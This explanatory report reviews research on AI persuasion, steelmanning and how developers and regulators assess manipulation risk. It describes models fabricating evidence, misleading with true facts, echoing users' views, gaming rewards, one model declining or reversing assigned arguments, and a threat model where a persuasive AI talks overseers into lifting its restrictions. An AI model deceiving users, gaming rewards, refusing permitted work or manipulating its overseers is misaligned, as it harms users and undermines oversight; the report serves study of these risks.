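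| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently from the other models. The experiment had no control group, so the figures are changes from before to after the conversation. Similar earlier experiments found almost no change in people who talked to a model about another topic.

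Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini but raised belief more, so permission to lie doesn't explain the differences between models.

Without the accuracy instruction, models were not consistently better at moving average belief towards the truth than away from it. GPT-4o moved people about equally far in both directions. In the fourth experiment, Gemini did better arguing against the theories, while Claude and Grok did slightly better arguing for them. Costello and colleagues' explanation is that models persuade by supplying many apparent facts. False claims that look like facts also work, since people can't check them during a conversation.

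The choice of participants may also have contributed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes experiments in which arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Costello's participants were chosen because they were not very confident. Even among confident people, GPT-5 won agreement for 78% of true answers and 63% of false ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

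Arguing against a false theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many people who heard the case for a theory came to think it might have some truth to it, while a smaller number who heard the case against it more or less abandoned it.

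Participants had a better impression of the model when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5), more informative and less adversarial, and they did not think it was more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for the theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against it. This is probably because they had picked a theory they half believed, so a model that argued against it was challenging their judgement.

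The difference in trust is small, but people who trusted AI more at the start moved further in both directions. A model that misleads someone could therefore make them slightly easier to mislead next time, though the experiments didn't test this. People may need help from outside the conversation. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it was badly wrong. The researchers think tools for checking answers can restore some scepticism.

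### Corrections and social media posts

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They also talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. This reduced belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

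So the new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least under very favourable conditions. The correction came within minutes, from a model with access to exactly what the person had heard, and included an admission that the first model had probably misled them. Someone who reads a misleading case online gets none of this. Participants also gave their last rating right after the correction, so we don't know how long its effect lasted.

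The clearest advantage for truth was in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for it, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. There was no clear change with Gemini.

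Differences in belief change don't explain this gap. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a reader persuaded by a one-sided case may still hesitate to pass it on, though a campaigner printing leaflets probably won't.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

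Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect when arguing for the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against them hardly changed.

In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, the model didn't do so. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average change in the other 85.2%, then

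0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives an *x* of about 7.8 points. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and conversations in which the model didn't support the theory account for the rest. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the model changing sides. The estimate is rough, because the model may have been readier to argue for the more plausible theories.

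The result also comes from one model, and the researchers didn't preregister that experiment separately. More importantly, the instruction to be accurate replaced one that explicitly permitted lying. An ordinary chatbot has neither instruction, so telling it to be accurate might change its behaviour less.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were already required to be accurate. Although it was allowed to invent evidence, it argued for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of the claims it made in favour of the theories were false.

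Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, argued for the theory 97% of the time. Kowal and colleagues had found that recent Claude models almost never argued for extreme acts such as violent crimes, so a model trained to refuse such requests may still promote a falsehood.

Ignoring the instruction protected Costello's participants, who hadn't asked anyone to persuade them. But it would be unhelpful to a teacher who asks for the best case for a conspiracy theory so that a class can practise answering it. Costello's experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would do what the teacher asks.

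### Misleading people with true facts

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were mostly false. It could do this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model might truthfully describe a secret experiment that a government once ran on its citizens, and leave the reader to infer that another is under way.

In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Those conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence. But the instruction to be accurate reduced belief change even when the model kept arguing for its assigned side, so it probably did more than remove false claims, and may also have made the model hedge.

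Checking for missing facts wouldn't catch every slanted answer either. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language model set-ups six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. Sometimes they added that an institution wanted the summary to serve a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The models then still included nearly all the same facts, but tended to put the favourable ones first and describe them more warmly, or play down the others. For instance, a cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

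For GPT-5.4, the goal shifted the wording by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the order by only 0.06. Giannouris and colleagues didn't measure whether these shifts change readers' decisions.

People also find it hard to agree on what counts as misleading. In the research on trust in AI assistants, two coders agreed less often about misleading statements than about any other feature of the conversations. Persuaders who used misleading statements were more likely to succeed, but they nearly always used false ones too, so the result doesn't show how well misleading statements work alone. A developer that penalised only false claims might end up training a model to mislead people with true ones.

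The newsletter article *Steel-Manning Can Be More Useful Than Fact-Checking* points out that an argument can mislead through its choice and order of facts even when every fact is correct. Fact-checking such an argument reveals no errors, but a good case for the other side can supply what the argument left out.

Requiring accuracy does even less to limit persuasion on the part of the rent control dispute that is about values, because fact-checking can't settle it. GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories just as persuasively when it had to be accurate, so an accurate case for a rent cap might also persuade a tenant as much as a careless one. Requiring accuracy makes it harder to persuade people of falsehoods, but it doesn't make a model less persuasive in general.

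### Which views should get a best case

Anthropic asks Claude to give the best case for "most" viewpoints, which leaves open what to exclude. Philosophers of education have long debated the similar question of what schools should teach as controversial. Robert Dearden proposed that teachers should present an issue as controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand defended this "epistemic criterion" in 2008 and again in *Revisited* (2025). Applied to Claude, the criterion would allow the best case for and against rent control, but not for and against a flat Earth.

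Research on the media gives another reason to stop steelmanning where the evidence is settled. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes false balance as treating verifiable facts by a rule meant for opinions, and cites evidence that a false position can sway an audience even when it comes with a fact-check. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that false balance can also make people underestimate how much scientists agree. In its own tests, however, false balance wasn't the main way language models failed when talking to science sceptics.

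Hess and McAvoy take the opposite view to Dearden. They want students to be ready for the debates that matter in politics, even if some of the positions are irrational. *Engaging with “Fringe” Beliefs* (McCormick, 2023) collects further reasons to engage with clearly false beliefs. Mill warned that a true belief nobody challenges becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth", and the philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that people have an obligation to answer even crackpot challenges to what they know.

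Answering a conspiracy theory can teach a person something they had never needed to spell out. *Toxic Conspiracy Theories as Epistemically Illuminating Falsehoods* (Buzaglo, 2025) gives the example of why vast conspiracies are unlikely. The press and the police are generally trustworthy, so the more people a crime involves and the longer it goes on, the more likely the public would have heard about it.

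The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* with a theory he believed as a teenager about a lost continent that supposedly appears in Greek, Aztec and Indonesian legends. Someone impressed by those similarities needs an explanation of them, and refusing to discuss the theory doesn't provide one.

Against this, McCormick cites Jeremy Fantl, who argues that a person can know an argument is misleading without being able to find the flaw. The argument shouldn't shake that person's confidence, but in practice it may. Rahman's study supports this worry, since about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing only the case for the wrong one.

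McCormick proposes engaging closed-mindedly, which means listening and trying to understand why someone holds the belief without ever treating it as possibly true. Fantl objects that this tends to be insincere, because it works by making the listener seem more open-minded than they are. McCormick accepts that people are less likely to change their minds if the listener says at the outset that they are closed-minded. A chatbot asked to explain a belief has less need to pretend, because its task is not to change anyone's mind.

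Accuracy also conflicts with faithfulness here, because believers in a flat Earth rest their case on false claims and wouldn't recognise a version without them as theirs. A model can avoid the conflict by attributing the claims to believers, explaining their appeal, and rebutting them in the same reply. Costello's corrections are some evidence that such rebuttals would work, though those corrections came with an explicit warning.

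*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) offers weaker support. Its evaluators were AI models playing people. Knowledge of misinformation strategies made AI-written false claims more believable, but briefing the evaluators on the same strategies more than offset this effect.

Many positions mix facts with values, so a developer would do better to apply the rule to individual claims than to whole viewpoints. A person may oppose compulsory vaccination because they think vaccines don't work, or because they think the state shouldn't force medical treatment on anyone. A model can make the strongest case against forced treatment, and report and rebut the claim that vaccines don't work.

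A model required to be accurate would still have to judge which claims are settled. McCormick acknowledges that what people call fringe may depend on who holds power, and that abolitionists once held a minority view. The label "conspiracy theory" is no better guide, because the theories Costello's participants named ranged from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19.

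## How large the influence risk is, and how companies and regulators assess it

A chatbot that follows an accuracy rule can still persuade people of anything the facts support, so it matters how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use. Most experiments can't show this, because the researchers pay people to stay for a whole argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use however they liked for eight weeks, and secretly instructed the chatbot to argue with some of them.

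### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues

Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers had built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had the usual features, such as web search and voice. Participants used it for four weeks before the main experiment so that it would be familiar.

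The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Velez and colleagues expected few Americans to have firm views on it, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs or money. They randomly assigned people to three groups:

| Group | People | During the eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | The chatbot argued against the person's view of UBI when the subject fitted | A chat about autumn |
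| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat that openly argued against the person's view of UBI |

The model's covert instruction was to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it came up naturally. All participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36. On the five-point scale participants used, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. They also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. The open conversation moved 21% of people to the side it argued for, and the covert argument moved 1%, which could easily be chance.

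The covert argument had little effect, partly because the chatbot seldom made it. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

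Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who heard the argument. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction could affect people only through such conversations, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rarity of these conversations therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the rest must come from how weak or distant the arguments were. The median covert conversation contained 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded, because it was larger among people who had discussed a suitable subject in the day before the survey.

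Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used it about as much as everyone else during the experiment, so any loss of business would have come later.

### What the experiment means for a requested steelman

The covert result bears mainly on *a*, the attempt rate. If steelman training gave a model a habit of arguing unasked, as Chang's experiment suggests it might, the habit might still change few opinions. Velez's chatbot had explicit instructions to argue for one side of one issue, and it barely changed anyone's opinion. A habit learned from arguing both sides wouldn't consistently favor one side, so its effect on average opinion would probably be even smaller.

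But a habit could also be stronger than Velez's instruction, because it would apply to any political subject the user raised and wouldn't be limited to two sentences. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they point out that post-training, which would include steelman training, can make a model more persuasive.

One of their side experiments suggests that ordinary training on users' preferences may discourage the habit. They took 437 messages that had led the covert chatbot to mention UBI, generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction, and scored the original and new replies with a public reward model. The original, more restrained replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Where the openly persuasive reply didn't mention UBI, the scores were about the same, so the reward model seems to have scored replies lower for the advocacy itself.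 The experiment used only one reward model and no user ratings, but a developer could easily repeat it on its own reward model.

A requested steelman is more like the open conversation. In both, the reader gives full attention to a sustained argument on a single subject and can see that it is an argument. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher on persuasive intent than the chat about autumn. Their opinions still moved a long way, so recognising advocacy doesn't cancel its effect.

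But 0.36 is probably too high for most steelmen. Velez's participants heard a case against their own view, whereas many users ask for the case for a view they already hold, so their opinions can shift less. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the conversation. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the larger effect lasted.

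A pilot in the same study is closer to a comparison of a lone steelman with a balanced answer. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, it argued that social media is good for mental health, volunteered no harms and hid that it was taking a side. For others, it gave benefits and harms about equal weight. People who had the one-sided version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who had the balanced version. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, and the last figure could be chance. Their agreement that scientists consider social media harmful stayed about 0.1 standard deviations lower for eight weeks. The researchers didn't preregister the pilot. It also differs from a steelman that a user requests, because that user would at least know that another side exists.

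The effect on public opinion depends on how many people ask. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections and voting. Suppose that one user in a hundred asks for the best case against rent control, and that it moves them by 0.36 standard deviations, as far as the open conversation moved Velez's participants. Average opinion among all users would shift by 0.0036 standard deviations, which no survey would detect. If steelman training made the case a quarter more effective, the average shift would still be only 0.0045, but the people who asked would move by 0.45 instead of 0.36, a substantial change for them.

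### Whether AI persuasion is happening outside experiments

In survey experiments, Chen and colleagues found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no sign that AI persuasion worked in the 2026 US midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans.

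Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. In one case that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those, or about two or three of every thousand targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which Tadepalli also cites, none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

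Simon attributes the gap between experiments and elections to the difficulty of getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest, because reaching people accounts for so much of the total.

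This is reasonable evidence that campaigns can't yet use AI to shift opinion by much. It is weaker evidence about chatbots that argue on request, because the advertisements were mostly not conversations, and models did best in experiments when they conversed with people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the texting as a way for campaigns to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low response rate is weak evidence about persuasion. An hour is also a demanding standard, since Hackenburg's conversations took nine minutes on average. The report on influence operations is from 2024, so it can't show what newer models would do.

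The midterm results are also hard to interpret. A four-point polling error has many possible causes and could easily hide a one-point effect of AI. Polls would already have included anyone the advertisements persuaded early in the campaign. And if chatbots moved some voters left and others right, the shifts would cancel out.

Simon's bottleneck also disappears when a user asks for an argument, because the user is already giving it attention. The nearest real-world example may be r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts there, and that these changed minds about as often as users at the 98th percentile. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments on similar posts and placed it only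 at the 78th percentile.

The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them is only suggestive. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a counsellor who specialised in abuse. Some of their success may have come from these inventions, which an honest steelman wouldn't contain. Still, the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, and the model did better with them than a ratings-based test had suggested.

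Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. That estimate covers much more than political argument, including building relationships and starting mass movements. Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon persuade better than the best humans, and that this ability would then give a hostile AI one of its most likely routes to power. If so, the lack of visible effects in 2026 is a poor guide to the effects of later models. A company that accepts this argument would want to measure its models' persuasiveness regularly, even while the effects are small.

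### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Costello's experiments with conspiracy theories showed that persuasion is a dual-use capability, one that people can use for good or harm. AI companies usually manage such capabilities by testing their strength and setting a level that requires added safeguards.

OpenAI took this approach to persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. Persuasion was one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, each with a risk scale from "low" to "critical". OpenAI's tests included the one in which contractors rated a model's arguments on posts like those from r/ChangeMyView.

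That test measured capability, and steelman training would probably have raised a model's score on it, because contractors who rate arguments make much the same judgement as graders who choose the stronger of two steelmen. The higher score might even have overstated the model's persuasiveness, since a model could learn to impress raters without changing anyone's opinion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, removed persuasion in April of that year. The tracked categories became biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. To qualify, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

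- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way without advanced AI.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could undo it.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its investigations of influence operations and its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. The exclusion is understandable, because a shift in opinion on rent control doesn't kill anyone, and the shifts in several experiments had largely faded within months.

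*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post about the change, calls OpenAI's argument unpersuasive. Its main objection is that OpenAI treats persuasion as an everyday, reversible problem, and that persuasion won't stay that way as models improve. For example, a very persuasive model might convince the people in charge of it to remove its restrictions, which could be severe and irreversible. The second version of the framework does briefly address this concern, by including social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help) as something a model might do during a long autonomous attack.

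Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now handle persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. It also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update to OpenAI's framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. If he is right, OpenAI could fine-tune a model to steelman without repeating its tests, even in the categories it tracks. The framework sets no threshold for persuasion.

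In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published rules with a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said that the framework shows how its practices align with legal requirements, including a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation where regulators expect it to, although persuasion is no longer among the risks it chose to track for itself.

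### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. DeepMind's framework dates from May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article on its history.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to the point where severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches it, because it believes manipulation does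 damage more slowly than other threats and society has ways to defend itself.

The threshold is based on a model's capability and requires that the consequences be severe. A modest rise in persuasiveness would fall well short of that threshold. Google also has a lower "tracked" level, meant to catch significant but less severe danger, for biological and chemical weapons and some other risks, but not for manipulation.

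Google's rules for retesting could also miss a rise in persuasiveness caused by steelman training. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for considering the model safe. Google decides this by checking models after each round of post-training, looking at features such as size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

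Such a check might have missed the 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o in Hackenburg's study. The gap probably came from post-training alone, so a review of size and origin would have shown nothing unusual, and general benchmarks mostly measure other skills. Google would probably notice a similar change in one of its own models only if it chose to run the shortened manipulation test.

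Google has tests that could measure the change. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later described their design. Researchers record a participant's attitude, then randomly assign the participant to a baseline without AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure the participant's attitude again, observe a choice the participant makes, and explain the study.

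These studies measure both efficacy, which is whether the model changes people's minds, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. Efficacy is the measure that would pick up steelman training, if Google ran the same study on a model before and after it. Propensity might not change at all, because a model can become more persuasive by finding better evidence. A developer that looked only at manipulative tactics would then conclude that the training had been harmless. (The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation could miss the rise too, because it ignores whether attempts succeed.)

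### The European rules

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models and requires signatories to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. This means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

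This definition is unusually broad because it includes persuasion as well as deception, so a model could contribute to the risk without saying anything false. Under the code, companies should define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and may add propensity and other measures. They should also reconsider their assessment when further training changes a model materially. Of these rules, the code gives companies the clearest reason to check whether steelman training has made a model more persuasive. But companies choose most of the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that tested only for deceptive tactics could miss an increase in persuasiveness that measuring persuasion before and after training would reveal.

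Article 5 of the AI Act is binding and has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A companion rule prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

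Article 5 therefore concerns harm and the method that produced it. A model's capability is irrelevant until someone uses it in a prohibited way, and a change of opinion doesn't count unless it leads to a harmful decision. The European Commission's guidelines on the article also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which the purpose is open and people remain able to choose for themselves.

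Suppose a landlord's chatbot falsely tells a tenant that the city has abolished its rent cap, and she signs a lease that costs her thousands of euros more than the law allows. That could well be illegal, even if the chatbot is generally unpersuasive and fools only her. Giving voters an accurate case against rent caps would almost certainly be legal if they had asked for it and knew it was one-sided, even if it persuaded a million of them.

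## How a developer could train for steelmanning and check for persuasion

None of these rules tells a developer how to teach a model to steelman, and much depends on what the training rewards. There are four obvious candidates:

| The developer rewards a case when | What the model probably learns | Easiest way to game the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the view recognise it as theirs | To state a view in its holders' own terms | Repeat popular slogans or flatter the supporters |
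| Readers can restate it correctly | To explain clearly | Drop the difficult points or coach readers for the test |
| A judge finds it convincing | To argue well and sound certain | Invent evidence or exploit the judge's biases |
| Readers change their minds | To persuade | Deceive or pressure readers |

Only the last of these trains persuasion directly, but rewarding whatever convinces a judge comes close to doing so. Rewarding recognition or comprehension looks safer, because a model can score well on both without changing anyone's mind.

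### Asking supporters whether the case is theirs

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a version of Caplan's test on people. They asked 600 people on opposite sides of Brexit, veganism or Covid-19 vaccination to give three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with each reason from 1 to 7, without knowing which side its author was on.

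An imitated reason passed if real supporters agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with one another's reasons. The pass rate was about 54% for vaccination, 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

The comparison with real supporters was essential. When Brand and colleagues used a fixed standard instead, counting only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", 71% of the non-vegans' imitations passed but only 32% of the vegans' did. The gap arose because non-vegans were lukewarm about every reason for eating animal products, including those other non-vegans had written, and not because vegans were worse at imitating. Non-vegans agreed slightly more with the reasons for veganism than with these. A developer should therefore mix the model's cases with cases by real supporters, and ask raters whether a text states their own view, since people can agree with a reason that isn't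 theirs.

A model could game this reward by giving only common reasons. Brand and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for the best reasons, because they were testing whether people understood what their opponents typically think, but a steelman has to be strong as well as recognisable. One solution is to ask supporters to choose, from the cases they accept as their own, the one that puts their view best. This brings back some of the risk of rewarding persuasion, but supporters' choices are probably a poorer guide to what would win over a doubter than undecided graders' choices are.

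Flattery is harder to rule out. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models shifted their political stance to match the user's phrasing of a question. Swapping one side's preferred terms for the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the question's premise moved it by 1.14. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes models covering fewer views once a user has revealed a belief. A model that could tell who was rating it might learn to echo that person's views, so the developer should word the request neutrally and include nothing about the rater.

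### Measuring whether an answer represents people

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two goals that a developer might have. Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, and steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting a perspective that someone has specified. A steelman on request is steerable pluralism, while a response that makes the best case for every side is closer to Overton pluralism.

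*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured Overton pluralism by asking people whether a model's answer represented them. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three contested questions in their own words, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the participant's perspective, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated the answer at least 4 on average. The answer's score was the share of viewpoints it covered, so an answer that covered two of six viewpoints on a gun control question would score 0.33.

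The eight models averaged 0.39, and the score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of them represented it. These were answers to ordinary questions, so the models might have done much better if asked to make the case for each viewpoint separately. But the results suggest that people often don't recognise their own view in an answer that is supposed to cover the debate.

Ratings of how neutral a model seemed were no substitute for measuring how well it represented different viewpoints. Across seven of the models, those that represented more viewpoints tended to look less politically neutral to a different set of raters, with a correlation of −0.41. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a bland answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out minority views.

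Having people rate every answer during training would be slow and expensive, so a developer would want an AI judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. However, they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, keeping those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If we rank all eight models by Gemini's published scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by Gemini's scores but seventh by the participants' ratings. The scores were close together, so the rankings are unstable, but a developer using this judge would still need to keep checking it against real supporters.

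An average can also hide a group that feels misrepresented. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two hypothetical groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swapped these figures would match the overall average exactly but get both groups badly wrong. Supporters of rent control also fall into different groups, such as tenants worried about their own homes and socialists who object to private landlords altogether. A developer should check each group's rating of the case as well as the average.

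In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models with a reward for covering a list of viewpoints on each question. When this was the main reward, the answers kept getting longer because the model padded them to match more of the list. A second reward for making each viewpoint distinct stopped the growth without reducing coverage. An AI wrote the listed viewpoints and people only reviewed them, so the reward partly reflects one model's account of what people believe.

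### Testing readers after the text is gone

A comprehension reward needs a test that the model can't simply give readers the answers to. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, faced this problem when they trained AI maths tutors on a simulated student. Earlier tutors had earned their reward when the student solved the problem they had just discussed, with the tutor's messages still visible, and the easiest way to earn it was to state the answer. Macina and colleagues tested the student on a similar new problem instead, and hid everything the tutor had written. When the student improved, the reward was based on the share of the possible improvement:

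(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who solved 40% of attempts before the lesson and 70% after it would earn the tutor 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The tutors no longer earned a reward for telling the student the answer, but without a separate rule against it, they still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the students learned just as much. Macina and colleagues conclude that a model keeps a behaviour that doesn't lower its reward. They therefore penalised any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

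To train for steelmanning, a developer could have people read the model's case for a rent cap, then explain, without looking back at it, how a supporter would respond to a proposal the case didn't mention, such as an exemption for small landlords. Supporters of rent control would mark the answers. The tutors' behaviour suggests that this training wouldn't remove a persuasive style the model already had if the style neither helped nor hurt comprehension. To remove it, the developer would have to penalise it separately.

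The timing of the test also matters. Gradually withdrawing help is a useful teaching technique, but the tutors learned to stop doing it because they were rewarded for a single conversation and its benefits come later. If readers take the test within minutes, training won't reward explanations for being remembered a week later.

### Rewarding a convinced judge or a changed mind

Training models to convince a judge has worked poorly. Wen and colleagues trained models this way, and the models became more convincing but no better at their tasks. Models rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so the main problem was the imperfect reward.

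A judge that looks at both sides can correct some of this. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for treating opposing political subjects in a balanced way and for helpfulness, meaning direct, substantial answers. They argue that a model rewarded only for balance would learn to hedge, and one rewarded only for helpfulness would uncritically adopt whatever position the prompt invited. On prompts that tested balance, they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer earned little reward.

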